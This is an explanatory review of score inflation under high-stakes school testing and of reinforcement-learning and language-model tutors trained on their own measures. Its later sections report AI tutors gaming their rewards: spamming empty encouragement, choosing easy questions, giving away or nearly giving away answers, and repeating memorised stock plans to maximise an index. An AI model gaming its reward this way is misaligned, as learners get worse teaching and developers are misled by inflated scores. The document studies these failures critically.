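NAEP scores in Kentucky did improve later. Education Week (1999) listed the state as one of only five with statistically significant reading gains between 1992 and 1998. Kentucky's fourth-grade average rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but the share of pupils excluded from the test also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%, according to an analysis published by NCES, the federal education statistics agency. Some of the gain may have come from leaving out weaker readers.

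The more famous case was in Texas, where rising scores on the state test, TAAS, became known as the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those scores with the state's NAEP results. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading improved by 0.31 to 0.49 SD on TAAS, depending on the racial group. On NAEP it improved by 0.13 SD for white pupils and 0.15 SD for pupils of colour, and reading had improved nationally as well. The gap between white and black pupils shrank substantially on TAAS but widened slightly on NAEP.

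The same researchers gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after TAAS. Pupils who did well on TAAS maths tended to do well on a written maths test (a correlation of 0.46). But school averages on the two maths tests were almost unrelated (0.02), although the three added tests agreed closely with one another. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise because the schools were few, unrepresentative, and from one part of the state.

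They didn't observe what caused the differences, but TAAS was easy to prepare for. Texas released the questions every year, and the next year's test looked much the same. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. Thomas recalls that a Texas middle school cancelled his brother's art, music and gym classes at the time to make room for multiple-choice worksheets.

Texan children do seem to have made real gains that the state's test exaggerated. Their fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 SD between 1992 and 1996, clearly more than in the country as a whole. A RAND ranking of 44 states, reproduced in Education Week (2000), put Texas second for average NAEP gains from 1990 to 1996.

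### Chicago, Kenya and the pupils near the pass mark

Jacob's study of Chicago is more detailed because he could follow individual pupils. From 1996–97, the city's pupils in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, or attend summer school and retake it. Those who failed again generally repeated the year. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and its staff could lose their jobs.

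Chicago's scores on the Iowa test rose by about 0.35 SD in maths and 0.25 SD in reading relative to other Midwestern cities. On a state exam with lower stakes, its pupils' scores kept rising along their earlier trend, with no comparable jump. Success on the Iowa test's computation and basic number questions rose by 3.9 percentage points, against 1.7 points for estimation, data interpretation and word problems. The Iowa test emphasised basic skills more than the state exam did, which helps to explain why only its scores jumped.

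In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but they improved by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the exam and only 3.6 points on the first fifth. Jacob suggests that they kept concentrating where earlier pupils had given up. The earlier scores may therefore have understated what pupils could do, so a gain from persistence isn't new learning or quite score inflation.

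Schools also responded in ways unrelated to teaching maths or reading. The share of pupils in special education, whose scores often didn't count, rose from 11.6% to 13.9%. Scores in science and social studies, where no consequences were attached to results, rose a quarter to a half as much as in maths and reading. But they did rise, and Jacob says that pupils may not have lost much in other skills.

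The studies so far compare places and years, so other changes could have affected the results. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) report a randomised trial in 100 Kenyan primary schools. Half of the schools could win their teachers prizes worth up to 43% of a month's salary, based on pupils' exam results. Scores rose on the exams that determined the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam-preparation sessions.

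A pass mark adds another distortion, because a pupil just below the line can change a school's pass rate, while one far below it probably can't. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago's 1996 policy and the federal accountability law that followed in 2002. Both times, scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range, but the weakest pupils didn't gain, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Ho and Polikoff call this pattern triage. Jacob had found a milder version, in which pupils between the 10th and 50th percentiles gained more than classmates above or below that range. However, differences between schools mattered more than differences between pupils.

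These cases are extreme, and ordinary score inflation looks much smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that, across states with comparable tests between 2009 and 2024, state scores rose by about 0.05 SD more than NAEP scores in each two-year period. Kentucky's gap of 0.79 SD in two years was about 16 times as large. Teaching to the test is only one possible explanation for the modern gap, since the two tests also cover somewhat different material. NAEP is also an imprecise benchmark over short periods, because roughly half of the variation between states in its two-year changes is noise.

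### Can a better test solve the problem?

*Learned helplessness about “teaching to the test”*, a blog post by a former teacher, argues that schools should keep the pressure and fix the test. If a multiplication exam always asks for 5×5 and 7×8, schools will drill those two answers, and children may never learn 6×6. If the examiners instead draw random questions from the whole multiplication table each year, the best way to prepare is to teach the whole table.

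This is right for multiplication. Random questions have the same effect as the higher weight on skill B in the two-skill example, and they are easy to set because anyone can list all the possible questions. Testing this way is harder in subjects where nobody can write such a list. Readers of the post objected that music or conversational Spanish might need a skilled examiner for each pupil, and that good written tests take time, rooms and supervisors.

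Koretz told Education Week (2008) that some of the most serious score inflation on record occurred in Kentucky, on a test built around the state's own standards. People can inflate scores whenever they can predict a test's content, format or marking. Randomising the numbers in a question makes its answer unpredictable, but a pupil can still memorise the steps for that type of question.

The post concludes that the underlying problem is instead that "the teacher evaluates his or her own work". Teachers who write their own exams can improve their results by writing worse exams, so someone else should write them. That argument applies directly to a closed-loop tutor, whatever one thinks of random questions.

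Phelps, a long-standing defender of standardised testing, denies that high stakes cause score inflation. He blames cheating and lax security. His main example is a scandal from the 1980s, when every American state that used a certain kind of national test reported above-average scores, although those tests had no stakes. He has a point about security, and Texan teachers did supervise their own pupils' exams. But Jacob cites an estimate from his own work with Steven Levitt that cheating can't explain much of the rise in Chicago's scores. And a test with no formal penalties can still create pressure. Koretz counts publicity as a source of pressure, and a state that announces above-average scores gets publicity.

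### What tests and pressure can do well

The memory benefit of testing takes time to appear. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered, without feedback. Students who reread the passage remembered more of its ideas after five minutes (81% against 75%) but fewer after a week (42% against 56%).

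A score taken minutes after a lesson can make the weaker method look better. The experiment doesn't show that attaching rewards to the score helps, since the practice test worked without them.

Better evidence for accountability comes from Texas, where scores on the state test had been inflated. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. When a school was at risk of the lowest rating, its pupils scored higher on the state exam. They were also more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned more at 25, outcomes that are hard to produce with test-taking tricks.

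Under the same state test, pressure on better schools to reach a higher rating had no such benefit overall, and their low-scoring pupils ended up with less education and lower earnings. A plausible explanation is that schools in danger of failing had basic teaching to improve, while better schools could raise their rating more easily by changing which pupils' scores counted.

### Where the comparison with software holds

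An AI tutor has no career to protect, so low scores won't lead it to start teaching test-taking tricks. If its rule is to move on after three right answers, it will apply the same rule next year whatever the scores are. Its maker does have something at stake, since good scores help to sell the product. The experience of schools is therefore more relevant to the maker's loop than to the lesson loop.

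Once a company selects for the score, several things that limited the damage in schools are missing. Teachers had to guess this year's questions from last year's, but a closed-loop tutor has every item and may have just written it. Schools also found it hard to target individual pupils, which may be why Chicago's gains varied more between schools than within them. Software already chooses each pupil's work separately. If its maker tracks how many students reach a threshold, as Khan Academy does with its two skills a week, the easiest way to raise that number may be to focus on students who are already close.

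Teachers often keep teaching things that aren't on the exam because they think those things matter. The flat wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model relies on that motivation. A program trained to raise a score gives no weight to an unmeasured skill unless a developer adds some. The closest equivalent to a flat wage would be to let the tutor use its marks to plan lessons while the company judges the product by other evidence.

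Holmstrom and Milgrom's second remedy was to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A school can do this by having the software handle fraction practice and a teacher handle discussion, proofs and essays. It also has to protect the teacher's hours, or the work with a visible score will gradually fill the timetable.

Evidence that a test works can also go out of date. Ho and Polikoff, following Koretz, warn that checks made while nothing depends on a test aren't enough to support its use once something does. A mastery estimate might predict exam results well in a pilot, then stop doing so after a year of product changes chosen to raise the estimate. Kentucky and Texas discovered their score inflation because NAEP already existed and large numbers of pupils had taken the same tests. If a tutor writes new questions for every student, there is no common test whose results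 can be compared.

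## What does a tutoring program do when it is rewarded by its own measure?

In simulations, tutors trained by reinforcement learning have learned some odd behaviors. With real students, the more common problem has been that the trained tutor teaches no better than an ordinary one.

### Tutoring as a reinforcement-learning problem

Besides the actions and the reward, a developer has to define the state, which is what the program has recorded about the student so far, such as her answers, her speed and her mastery estimates. Training then produces a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state, and adjusts it to make the total reward as large as possible:

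$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right]$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward after step *t*, *T* is the number of steps, and 𝔼 means the average over students. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much.

The reward can be engagement, which is easy to record. Mandel, Liu and colleagues, in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014), trained a program to order the early puzzles in Refraction, an online game about fractions. Players could leave at any time, which made a final test impractical, so the program earned a point for each set of puzzles a player finished after the first. Among 2,000 players, it earned 32% more than a random order did. It mostly chose between two sequences, depending on how the player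 had done in the introduction. As far as the researchers could tell, players who did well went on to halving, while those who did badly got spatial puzzles with no mathematics. That may be a good way to keep a struggling child playing, but a finished puzzle is weak evidence of learning, because players could solve most levels eventually by trial and error.

A mastery estimate can favour easy questions when it is used as a reward, even though it looks like a safer one. The twelve-year-old learning percentages had an estimate of 0.69 after one right answer. Another right answer would raise it to 0.92, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.30. Suppose she has a 95% chance of getting an easy question right and a 60% chance with a harder one, and the tutor treats both as the same skill. Her estimate would average 0.89 after the easy question and 0.67 after the harder one. A program rewarded for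 raising the estimate will choose the easy question, regardless of which would teach her more.

Researchers who train tutors this way typically use a later gain in test scores as the reward, according to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026). This is closer to what people want, but the score arrives only once, after dozens of decisions, and the program has to work out which of them helped. *Get a Head Start* (Gao, Yang and Chi, 2024) describes a probability tutor at North Carolina State University whose reward is the improvement between an exam before the tutoring and one after it. The tutor tracks 142 features of a student's work and decides whether to show her a worked solution, solve the next problem with her or leave her to solve it alone. The developers had five years of records from 1,148 students to train it on.

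### A simulated tutor that learned to encourage

Olukola and Rahimi compared several rewards in a simulated Python course with 27 concepts. They ran four versions of the tutor with struggling, average and advanced simulated students, for a total of 120 sessions and 18,000 interactions. The tutor could choose from eight actions, ranging from encouraging the student to setting a challenge. Encouragement raised engagement more than any other action did but taught the simulated students nothing.

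The version rewarded only for engagement used encouragement 25.8% of the time, and the version rewarded only for mastery used it 1.9% of the time. A third version, whose reward was weighted 50% on mastery, 30% on engagement and 20% on choosing suitable actions, used encouragement 32.6% of the time. That is more than the engagement-only version, although one would expect a mixed reward to produce a rate between the other two.

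The weights are misleading, though, because the simulation multiplied engagement by 3 and mastery by 100 before applying them. One encouragement could raise engagement by 0.8, which added 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the reward. (The paper's own figure, 0.24, leaves out the multiplication by 3.) A typical teaching step raised mastery by about 0.01, which added 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, before counting any effect on engagement. So encouragement could easily earn more reward than teaching, even though mastery had a weight of 0.5 and engagement only 0.3. A company could make the same mistake in a real product, since anyone who read the weights would think mastery came first.

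The fourth version kept the mixed reward but had to follow two rules. It could teach a concept only to a student who had the prerequisites, and its recent actions had to demand a minimum average level of mental effort. Its use of encouragement fell to 12.2%. When Olukola and Rahimi removed the effort rule, the tutor tended to repeat a single action. In one session, 133 of its 150 actions were encouragement.

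They summarised each version's behaviour in a severity index:

$$\text{severity} = \frac{V}{V_{\max}} \times \sqrt{\frac{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + v_3^2}{3}}$$

*V* is the total reward the version earned, and *V*<sub>max</sub> is the highest total among the four versions. The three *v* terms measure how often the tutor let progress stall, asked for too little effort, or let engagement run ahead of mastery. A tutor gets a high score if it earns a lot of reward while often failing in these ways.

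| Version | Use of encouragement | Share of highest reward | Rule-breaking | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Mixed | 32.6% | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.317 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.105 |
| Mixed, with constraints | 12.2% | 0.433 | 0.237 | 0.102 |

The drop from 0.317 to 0.102 is less impressive than it looks, because the software forced the constrained tutor to follow the effort rule, and rarely breaking that rule improves a tutor's score on the index. Tutors that earn less reward also get better scores. The mastery-only version broke the rules more often than the constrained one but got almost the same score because it earned less reward. The reward totals aren't really comparable either, since each reward formula counts different things.

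It is also unclear how much the simulated students lost. "Mastery" here is only a number that each teaching action raises by a preset amount, adjusted for the type of student. For average students, it rose by 0.012 under the mixed reward and by 0.017 with the constraints, a difference that could be due to chance. Students mastered no more than about one of the 27 concepts in any version. Encouragement taught nothing only because Olukola and Rahimi set its effect to zero. They call this a worst case, since real encouragement can keep a struggling student going. We therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how often real tutors would behave like this. It is still useful for showing that a sensible-looking mixture of rewards led to more empty encouragement than rewarding engagement alone.

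### A simulated student who never forgets

*PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026), a paper for the American Society for Engineering Education's annual conference, describes a simulated tutor with only three actions: teach, quiz and review. The tutor lost one point for every step and 0.2 for each wrong quiz answer, gained one for each correct answer, and got 500 once the student had mastered everything. After training, it brought the student to full mastery in about 25 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing.

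Hallmark calls the trained policy "quiz-dominant" and attributes this to the immediate point for a correct answer. But quizzes made up only 36.1% to 38.6% of the tutor's actions, depending on how much detail it had about the student, compared with a third in the fixed cycle. The tutor gave fewer quizzes per student, about nine or ten instead of twelve, because its courses were shorter, and it cut review the most.

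In this simulator, cutting review was correct because the students never forgot anything. Real students forget, so a tutor that learned its policy here would bring them to "mastery" quickly but without the review they need to keep it. More training wouldn't have helped, since neither the state nor the reward included the passage of time. Hallmark's main argument is that a trained policy can reveal what a designer has left out, and this example supports it well.

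The exact figures deserve less trust. A baseline that chose actions at random averaged exactly 37.33 steps in every run, which is very unlikely for a random process. A tutor that collects 500 points after about 25 steps should also end with around 480, but the paper reports about 123.

Richard Atkinson had already accounted for forgetting in a 1972 experiment on German vocabulary. His model classed each word as not learned, learned temporarily or learned permanently, and the program aimed to maximise the number learned permanently. Its students did 108% better than those who got the words in random order. Students who chose which words to study did 53% better than the random-order group.

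### What happened with real students

A 2019 review collected 41 studies in which researchers tested a trained teaching policy on real learners against some other way of ordering lessons. In 21 studies, the trained policy beat every alternative, usually on a test or on the time students took to reach mastery. Ten found no significant difference, and one found that the trained policy did worse.

This is a good record, but many of the alternatives were weak. Of the studies that found an advantage, either overall or for weaker students, 71% had compared the trained policy only with a random order or with other policies that nobody had shown to work well, compared with 35% of the remaining studies. Random order isn't always bad, since it spreads out the practice of each word in a vocabulary list. But a trained policy that beats it may not beat lessons planned by an experienced teacher.

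Success also depended on the material. Trained policies won in 11 of 14 studies of memorising pairs, such as foreign words and their translations, a task for which psychologists have good models of how people forget. No study found a clear win when the program had to order topics that build on one another, as a school mathematics tutor must.

Trained policies did less well in classrooms than in laboratories. Only three of the 15 classroom studies found a significant advantage for the trained policy, though another four found one for weaker students. A likely reason is that laboratory students often met the material only through the program, while classroom students may also have been learning it from their teachers.

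These null results aren't evidence of reward hacking. Nearly all the studies aimed to improve how much or how fast students learned, and most of the trained policies that did not beat the alternatives did no harm. A study in 2000 gives a clearer warning. It trained a tutor to reduce the time students spent on each problem, and the tutor succeeded, but it could have done so by choosing quick problems.

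### Why the forecasts were too good

Developers can't try every policy on children, so they fit a model of learning to old records, use it to find a promising policy, and often use the same model to predict how well that policy will work. The prediction is then likely to be too high.

Suppose a developer compares ten equally good policies, and students taught by any of them would score 8 out of 16 on average. The model's forecasts of that score are off by random amounts, with a standard deviation of one point. The policy that looks best will have a forecast of about 9.5, although it is no better than the others. Training searches through far more than ten policies, so it has many more chances to find one whose forecast is too high.

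A more accurate model of students doesn't necessarily solve this. When Mandel and colleagues made their model of Refraction players more detailed, it predicted new players' behaviour better, but the policies they derived from it got worse. The extra detail apparently described behaviour that was mostly irrelevant to choosing the next puzzle.

They judged policies without a student model, using importance sampling. Their old records came from players who had received puzzles in random order. By chance, some of those players had received the same puzzles that the new policy would have chosen, and their results show how the policy would have done. This works for short courses such as Refraction's, which has six decisions. With three options at each decision, an average of one record in 729 matches. With 40 decisions, there would be practically no matches.

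For longer courses, *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) proposes testing each policy on several different student models, including ones that played no part in designing it. The results form a table like this one, with invented scores out of 16:

| | Model used to design policy A | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current lessons | 8.0 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Policy A | 10.2 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Policy B | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

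A developer with only the first model would choose policy A. Policy B is the safer choice, because all three models predict an improvement.

The same researchers later used the matrix to choose a policy for their own tutor, which taught fractions to American fourth and fifth graders. In an earlier experiment, none of their trained policies had beaten a simple one that cycled through three topics. Pupils on the simple policy had completed about 48 problems each, compared with 28 or fewer on the others. The researchers therefore designed a new policy that gave the quickest problems first and skipped problems on skills the software already counted as mastered. The models in the matrix predicted that it would raise test scores by 0.31 to 2.23 points out of 16, and most predicted at least one point.

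In a trial with 220 pupils, the average score was 7.97 under the new policy and 8.12 under the simple one. Pupils on the new policy improved slightly more from their starting scores (1.55 points against 1.32), but neither difference was significant.

The researchers found two probable causes. The first was that these pupils differed from those in the old records, and the models predicted a much smaller benefit for pupils from one particular school district. The second was the time each problem took, which in every model in the matrix came from the old records. Some problems had been quick because pupils reached them late, after plenty of practice, and they took much longer when the new policy moved them to the start. The matrix can catch a mistake that only one model makes, but all of them made this one.

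### Trials since 2019

Some newer trials still judge the program mainly by measures taken within it. *Raising Student Completion Rates with Adaptive Curriculum and Contextual Bandits* (2022) reports a randomised trial on the online learning platform Korbit, which used a bandit algorithm to choose the order of exercises. A bandit algorithm is a simple form of reinforcement learning that picks each action for its immediate reward. In the trial, more students completed their work and engagement improved. Completion matters because students who abandon a course stop learning from it, but an algorithm can also raise completion by choosing easier exercises.

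*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) compared trained and random choices of feedback in six science subjects, over about 166,000 sessions. In biology, when students tried a question again, they answered correctly 68.3% of the time with trained choices and 58.5% with random ones. The share of successful sessions rose less, from 67.6% to 71.2%. In the other five subjects, the gain on repeated questions was also larger than the gain in successful sessions, by roughly two to four times. Feedback that nearly gives away the answer would produce this pattern, but so would good feedback whose benefits take time to appear, and these figures don't distinguish between the two.

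*Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method, ordinary knowledge tracing, for adapting the support that students receive. On a post-test that scored accuracy, speed and the number of steps, both groups did significantly better than students without adaptive support, but did not differ significantly from each other.

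*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured learning by an exam score. Students with the trained tutor spent longer on practice problems and made more attempts, and controlling for either factor reduced the tutor's effect on exam scores to nearly zero. The tutor therefore seems to have helped by keeping students practising, not by making each minute of practice more effective. This conclusion is tentative, because students who practise longer may differ in other ways. If it is right, engagement isn't such a bad thing to reward, as long as students spend the extra time on real exercises.

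An average can also hide students who do badly. In Gao and colleagues' trial of 140 students, the policy selected by standard forecasting methods did better than one designed by experts. The two largest groups made average gains of 18 and 14 on the paper's scale, but scores in two small groups fell by an average of 12 and 20. One of these small groups rushed through the problems, and the other overused hints and made many mistakes. Only seven students from the two groups had used this policy, too few to establish that it harmed them.

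## Does training a language-model tutor on a teaching score make it teach better?

Training usually raises the score, but there is little evidence so far that it improves the teaching. In one study, educators thought the instruction had become much worse. A language-model tutor writes its own explanations, hints and lesson plans, so training it requires a score for those as well as for its choice of exercises. The score can come from a rubric (a list of criteria for good teaching) or from how well a simulated student does afterwards.

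### An index of adaptivity

A good tutor teaches a complete beginner differently from someone who has learned the wrong rule. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, built a score for this, called the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index. They gave a language model a short description of a learner and asked it to plan five activities. For each activity the model had to make five decisions, and each decision had four options arranged along a range:

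| Decision | One end of the range | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Content complexity | Foundational exposition | Critical, advanced material |
| Cognitive task | Building a first picture of the topic | Connecting ideas |
| Support | Directive guidance | Learner autonomy |
| Engagement | Receiving information | Collaborating |
| Disciplinary approach | Following procedures | Designing and creating |

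The researchers drew up tables, based on theories of learning, that scored each option from −1 to +1 for each kind of learner and goal. A decision's score was the average of the two or three table entries that applied to it, and the index was the average score over all 25 decisions.

They first audited Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, on 2,000 invented learners. Its average score was +0.29, whereas picking options at random would have averaged about +0.18, so the model adapted to the learner, but not by much.

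Next they tried to improve on this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. Google doesn't release Gemini's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they instead used Qwen3-32B, whose weights anyone can download. They trained it on 589 examples from the kinds of case that Gemini had handled worst, each showing the highest-scoring option for every decision.

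Thirty-one educators then rated plans for 38 of the learners, before and after the training. They didn't know about the index or which plans had changed. For the 30 learners whose original plans had scored lowest, the index rose from +0.05 to +0.42, while the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. The other eight plans didn't change and got similar ratings in both rounds (4.39, then 4.51), so the raters hadn't simply become stricter.

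One complaint came up almost exclusively about the new plans, which was that they were monotonous. All five activities made the same choices.

### Why repetition gets the best score

The monotony follows from the way the index adds up:

$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{t=1}^{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5} s_d(o_{t,d},\,c)$$

Here *o<sub>t,d</sub>* is the option chosen for decision *d* in activity *t*, *c* is the learner's situation, and *s<sub>d</sub>* is the score from the tables. Each of the 25 terms depends on a single choice, so the highest total comes from maximizing each term separately. Because *c* is the same in every activity, the best option for a decision is also the same in every activity. Unless two options tie, the top-scoring plan therefore repeats that option every time.

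Suppose, using invented values, that directive guidance scores 0.8 for a novice, lighter support 0.4 and coaching 0. A teacher might plan two directive activities, then two with lighter support, then one with coaching. That plan averages 0.48 for support. Five directive activities average 0.8, although the student never gets to work with less help. More accurate tables wouldn't change this, because the index would still score activity five as if the learner were the same novice as in activity one.

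The trained model repeated itself in every plan, including plans for 200 learners who weren't in its training data. For the cognitive task, it also stopped distinguishing between learners and gave all 200 repeated practice. Its score on that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04. The overall index still rose from 0.30 to 0.42, because gains on the other four decisions outweighed the loss.

An obvious fix is to assume that the learner makes progress. When the researchers rescored the plans as if the learner moved up a stage every two activities, a fully repetitive plan was rarely the best one. The trained model still scored higher, but its advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07, and the new scores matched the educators' opinions no better than the old ones.

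They also tried training that corrected only one decision at a time, without changing how varied the plans were. On the training cases, the index went from about 0.19 to between 0.20 and 0.25 for three of the decisions, and fell to 0.10 for a fourth. The repetitive version reached 0.40. Most of the improvement available on this index came from repetition.

Another fault, unrelated to the formula, was that the index partly marked the tutor on information the tutor didn't have. Several of the tables depended on the learner's stage, from first orientation to full mastery, but the descriptions barely revealed it. Neither language model could identify the stage much better than chance, nor could a simple program trained on the text.

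### How much the ratings prove

The researchers worked out the best-scoring choices and trained the model to copy them, so every example was already repetitive and the model didn't discover the repetitive plans by trial and error. The formula shows where thorough training on this index would lead, but a developer using ordinary reinforcement learning might stop well before that point.

The ratings probably fell for a second reason too. In the training examples, each choice came with a description from a bank of 100 stock phrases, and the model memorised them. Of the 750 descriptions in the new plans for the 30 learners, 748 were word-for-word copies. Unlike Gemini's original descriptions, they hardly ever mentioned details of the learner. The new plans averaged 2.2 when raters complained of monotony, but even when raters didn't mention it, the average was only 3.2, far below the original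 4.46. The generic wording may therefore have caused much of the drop.

The comparison has other weak points. The original plans came from Gemini and the new ones from Qwen. Before training, Qwen scored about the same as Gemini on the index and varied its choices about as much, but no educator rated the plans it wrote at that stage. The educators saw new plans only for the weakest cases, all of which were in the training data.

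It is also unclear whether the index measured good teaching. Before any training, the educators rated Gemini's lowest-scoring plans (4.46) about as highly as its highest-scoring ones (4.39). Nine in ten ratings were a 4 or a 5, so any difference would have been hard to detect. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a measure can describe existing teaching accurately and still be harmful as a training target. The formula shows that this is logically possible, but their ratings give little evidence that this index was accurate.

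The paper recommends that anyone who publishes a teaching score also publish the answer that would get full marks. This seems like good advice, and it takes almost no effort. Most teachers would have immediately spotted the problem with this score.

### Rewarding the student's success

A developer can reward a tutor for its results instead of judging each of its choices. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor on 10,000 maths problems. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the student. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the problem again several times with the conversation still in its context, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct attempts.

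The simplest way to earn that reward is to state the answer, because the student can copy it. To discourage this, the researchers had a third language model judge each conversation for answer-giving and for helpfulness, and they subtracted a penalty if any of its verdicts was negative:

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

Here *r*<sub>sol</sub> is the share of correct attempts, *r*<sub>ped</sub> is 1 if the conversation passes every check and 0 if it fails any, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose a student succeeds 95% of the time after hearing the answer and 60% of the time after good hints. With no penalty, the reward is 0.95 for giving the answer and 0.60 for hinting. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the reward for giving the answer to 0.45. Hinting gets the higher reward whenever the penalty is above 0.35, but that threshold depends on the student and the problem, so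 a developer has to find a workable λ by experiment.

The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems, using a different model as the judge:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Penalty 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Penalty 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
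| Penalty 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Penalty 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Google's LearnLM 2.0 | 4.3 | 0.9% |

The penalty clearly reduces how often the tutor gives away solutions, but the effect doesn't grow steadily with the penalty. The tutor gave away more solutions at 1.0 than at 0.75, so some of the differences between settings are probably noise. Tutors with a low penalty also learned to stop just short of giving the solution, doing nearly all the work and leaving the student with something like "2+3=?".

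The first column doesn't show that the student learned, or that the trained tutors teach better than LearnLM, because the student was retrying the same problem with the tutor's hints in front of it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that showing real learning requires a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned, and that they haven't validated the method with real students.

### Hiding the tutor's words

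Three researchers at ETH Zurich, two of whom had worked on that tutor, later changed the test itself. In the method of Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, the simulated student has to solve a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story. The software also hides everything the tutor wrote, so the student can see only its own side of the conversation. The tutor's reward is based on the improvement as a share of the room for improvement:

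$$\text{gain} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

A student who goes from 40% to 55% on the new problem has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 0.25.

The tutor kept stating the answer even though doing so no longer earned anything extra under this test. When Macina and colleagues trained their smallest model on the gain alone, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations and its student's gain was 0.23. When they added two rules that replaced the reward with a fixed penalty if the tutor said something false or gave away the solution, the rate fell to 31% and the gain was 0.25. The simulated student did about equally well whether it had worked out the solution or copied it into its own messages, so the test couldn't distinguish the two. They conclude that a reward for learning isn't enough by itself, because training doesn't remove a habit that carries no penalty.

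This result is useful, though it comes from one training run per version. The count of solutions given away also depends on how it is measured. The two papers tested the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any tutor training. The first reported that it gave away the solution in 29% of conversations, and the second reported 93%. The second paper used a different judge and counted any hint that left only trivial work as giving away the solution. A developer who reports a low rate should therefore say what the judge counted.

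The training also changed how the tutor taught in unintended ways. The largest model asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%, which most teachers would welcome. But it stopped asking them to work independently. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so it ended before the benefits of letting the student practise alone could appear. The adaptivity index also gave no credit when students needed less help over time.

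On another test, a separate scoring model rated the largest tutor's replies above those of human teachers 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. That is encouraging, but it is also a teaching score, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that people learn more from this tutor.

### Predicting the next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible tutor replies for each point in a conversation and scored each reply in two ways. The first score was the predicted chance that the student would answer the tutor's next question correctly, and it ignored later questions. The second was GPT-4o's assessment against a rubric covering accuracy, hints, encouragement and not giving away the final answer. The researchers weighted the two scores equally and trained a small model,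 Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer the replies with higher totals.

The trained tutor's predicted success rate was 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors, and its rubric score was almost as high as GPT-4o's. According to the paper, the tutor did this mainly by asking more manageable questions. In one example problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student forgot to subtract the cost of the strawberries. The human tutor pointed this out and told the student to try again, which had a predicted success rate of 33%. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?", which had a predicted success rate of 84%.

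An easier question raises the prediction, just as it can raise a mastery estimate. The rubric was meant to prevent oversimplified questions, yet GPT-4o gave the division question 10 out of 10. Breaking a hard problem into steps is often good teaching, though, and the paper describes most of the tutor's questions as more demanding than this one.

Two university students also compared 50 replies from each source and preferred the trained tutor's on both measures. This is weak evidence, because they hardly agreed about which replies would lead to correct answers (0.06, where 0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is complete agreement). The work also involved no real learners, since GPT-3.5, a language model, played the students even in the original conversations.

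### Do simulated students behave like real ones?

Language models imitate real students only to a limited extent, and simply telling a chatbot to act like a student works badly. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) took about 2,000 real online chats between human tutors and pupils on Eedi, a maths platform. At each point in the chats, they had language models write the pupil's next message and compared it with what the pupil actually wrote.

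GPT-4.1, told to act like a student, made the same kind of move as the real pupil (such as answering or asking for information) 50% of the time. A much smaller model trained on real chats did so 68% of the time. Every method was poor at reproducing mistakes. When the real pupil got something wrong, GPT-4.1 made the same error 2% of the time, and the best trained model did so 8% of the time. Even with a summary of how the pupil behaved in that conversation, GPT-4.1 matched only 19% of the errors. Nobody knows how high these numbers could go, because real pupils are unpredictable.

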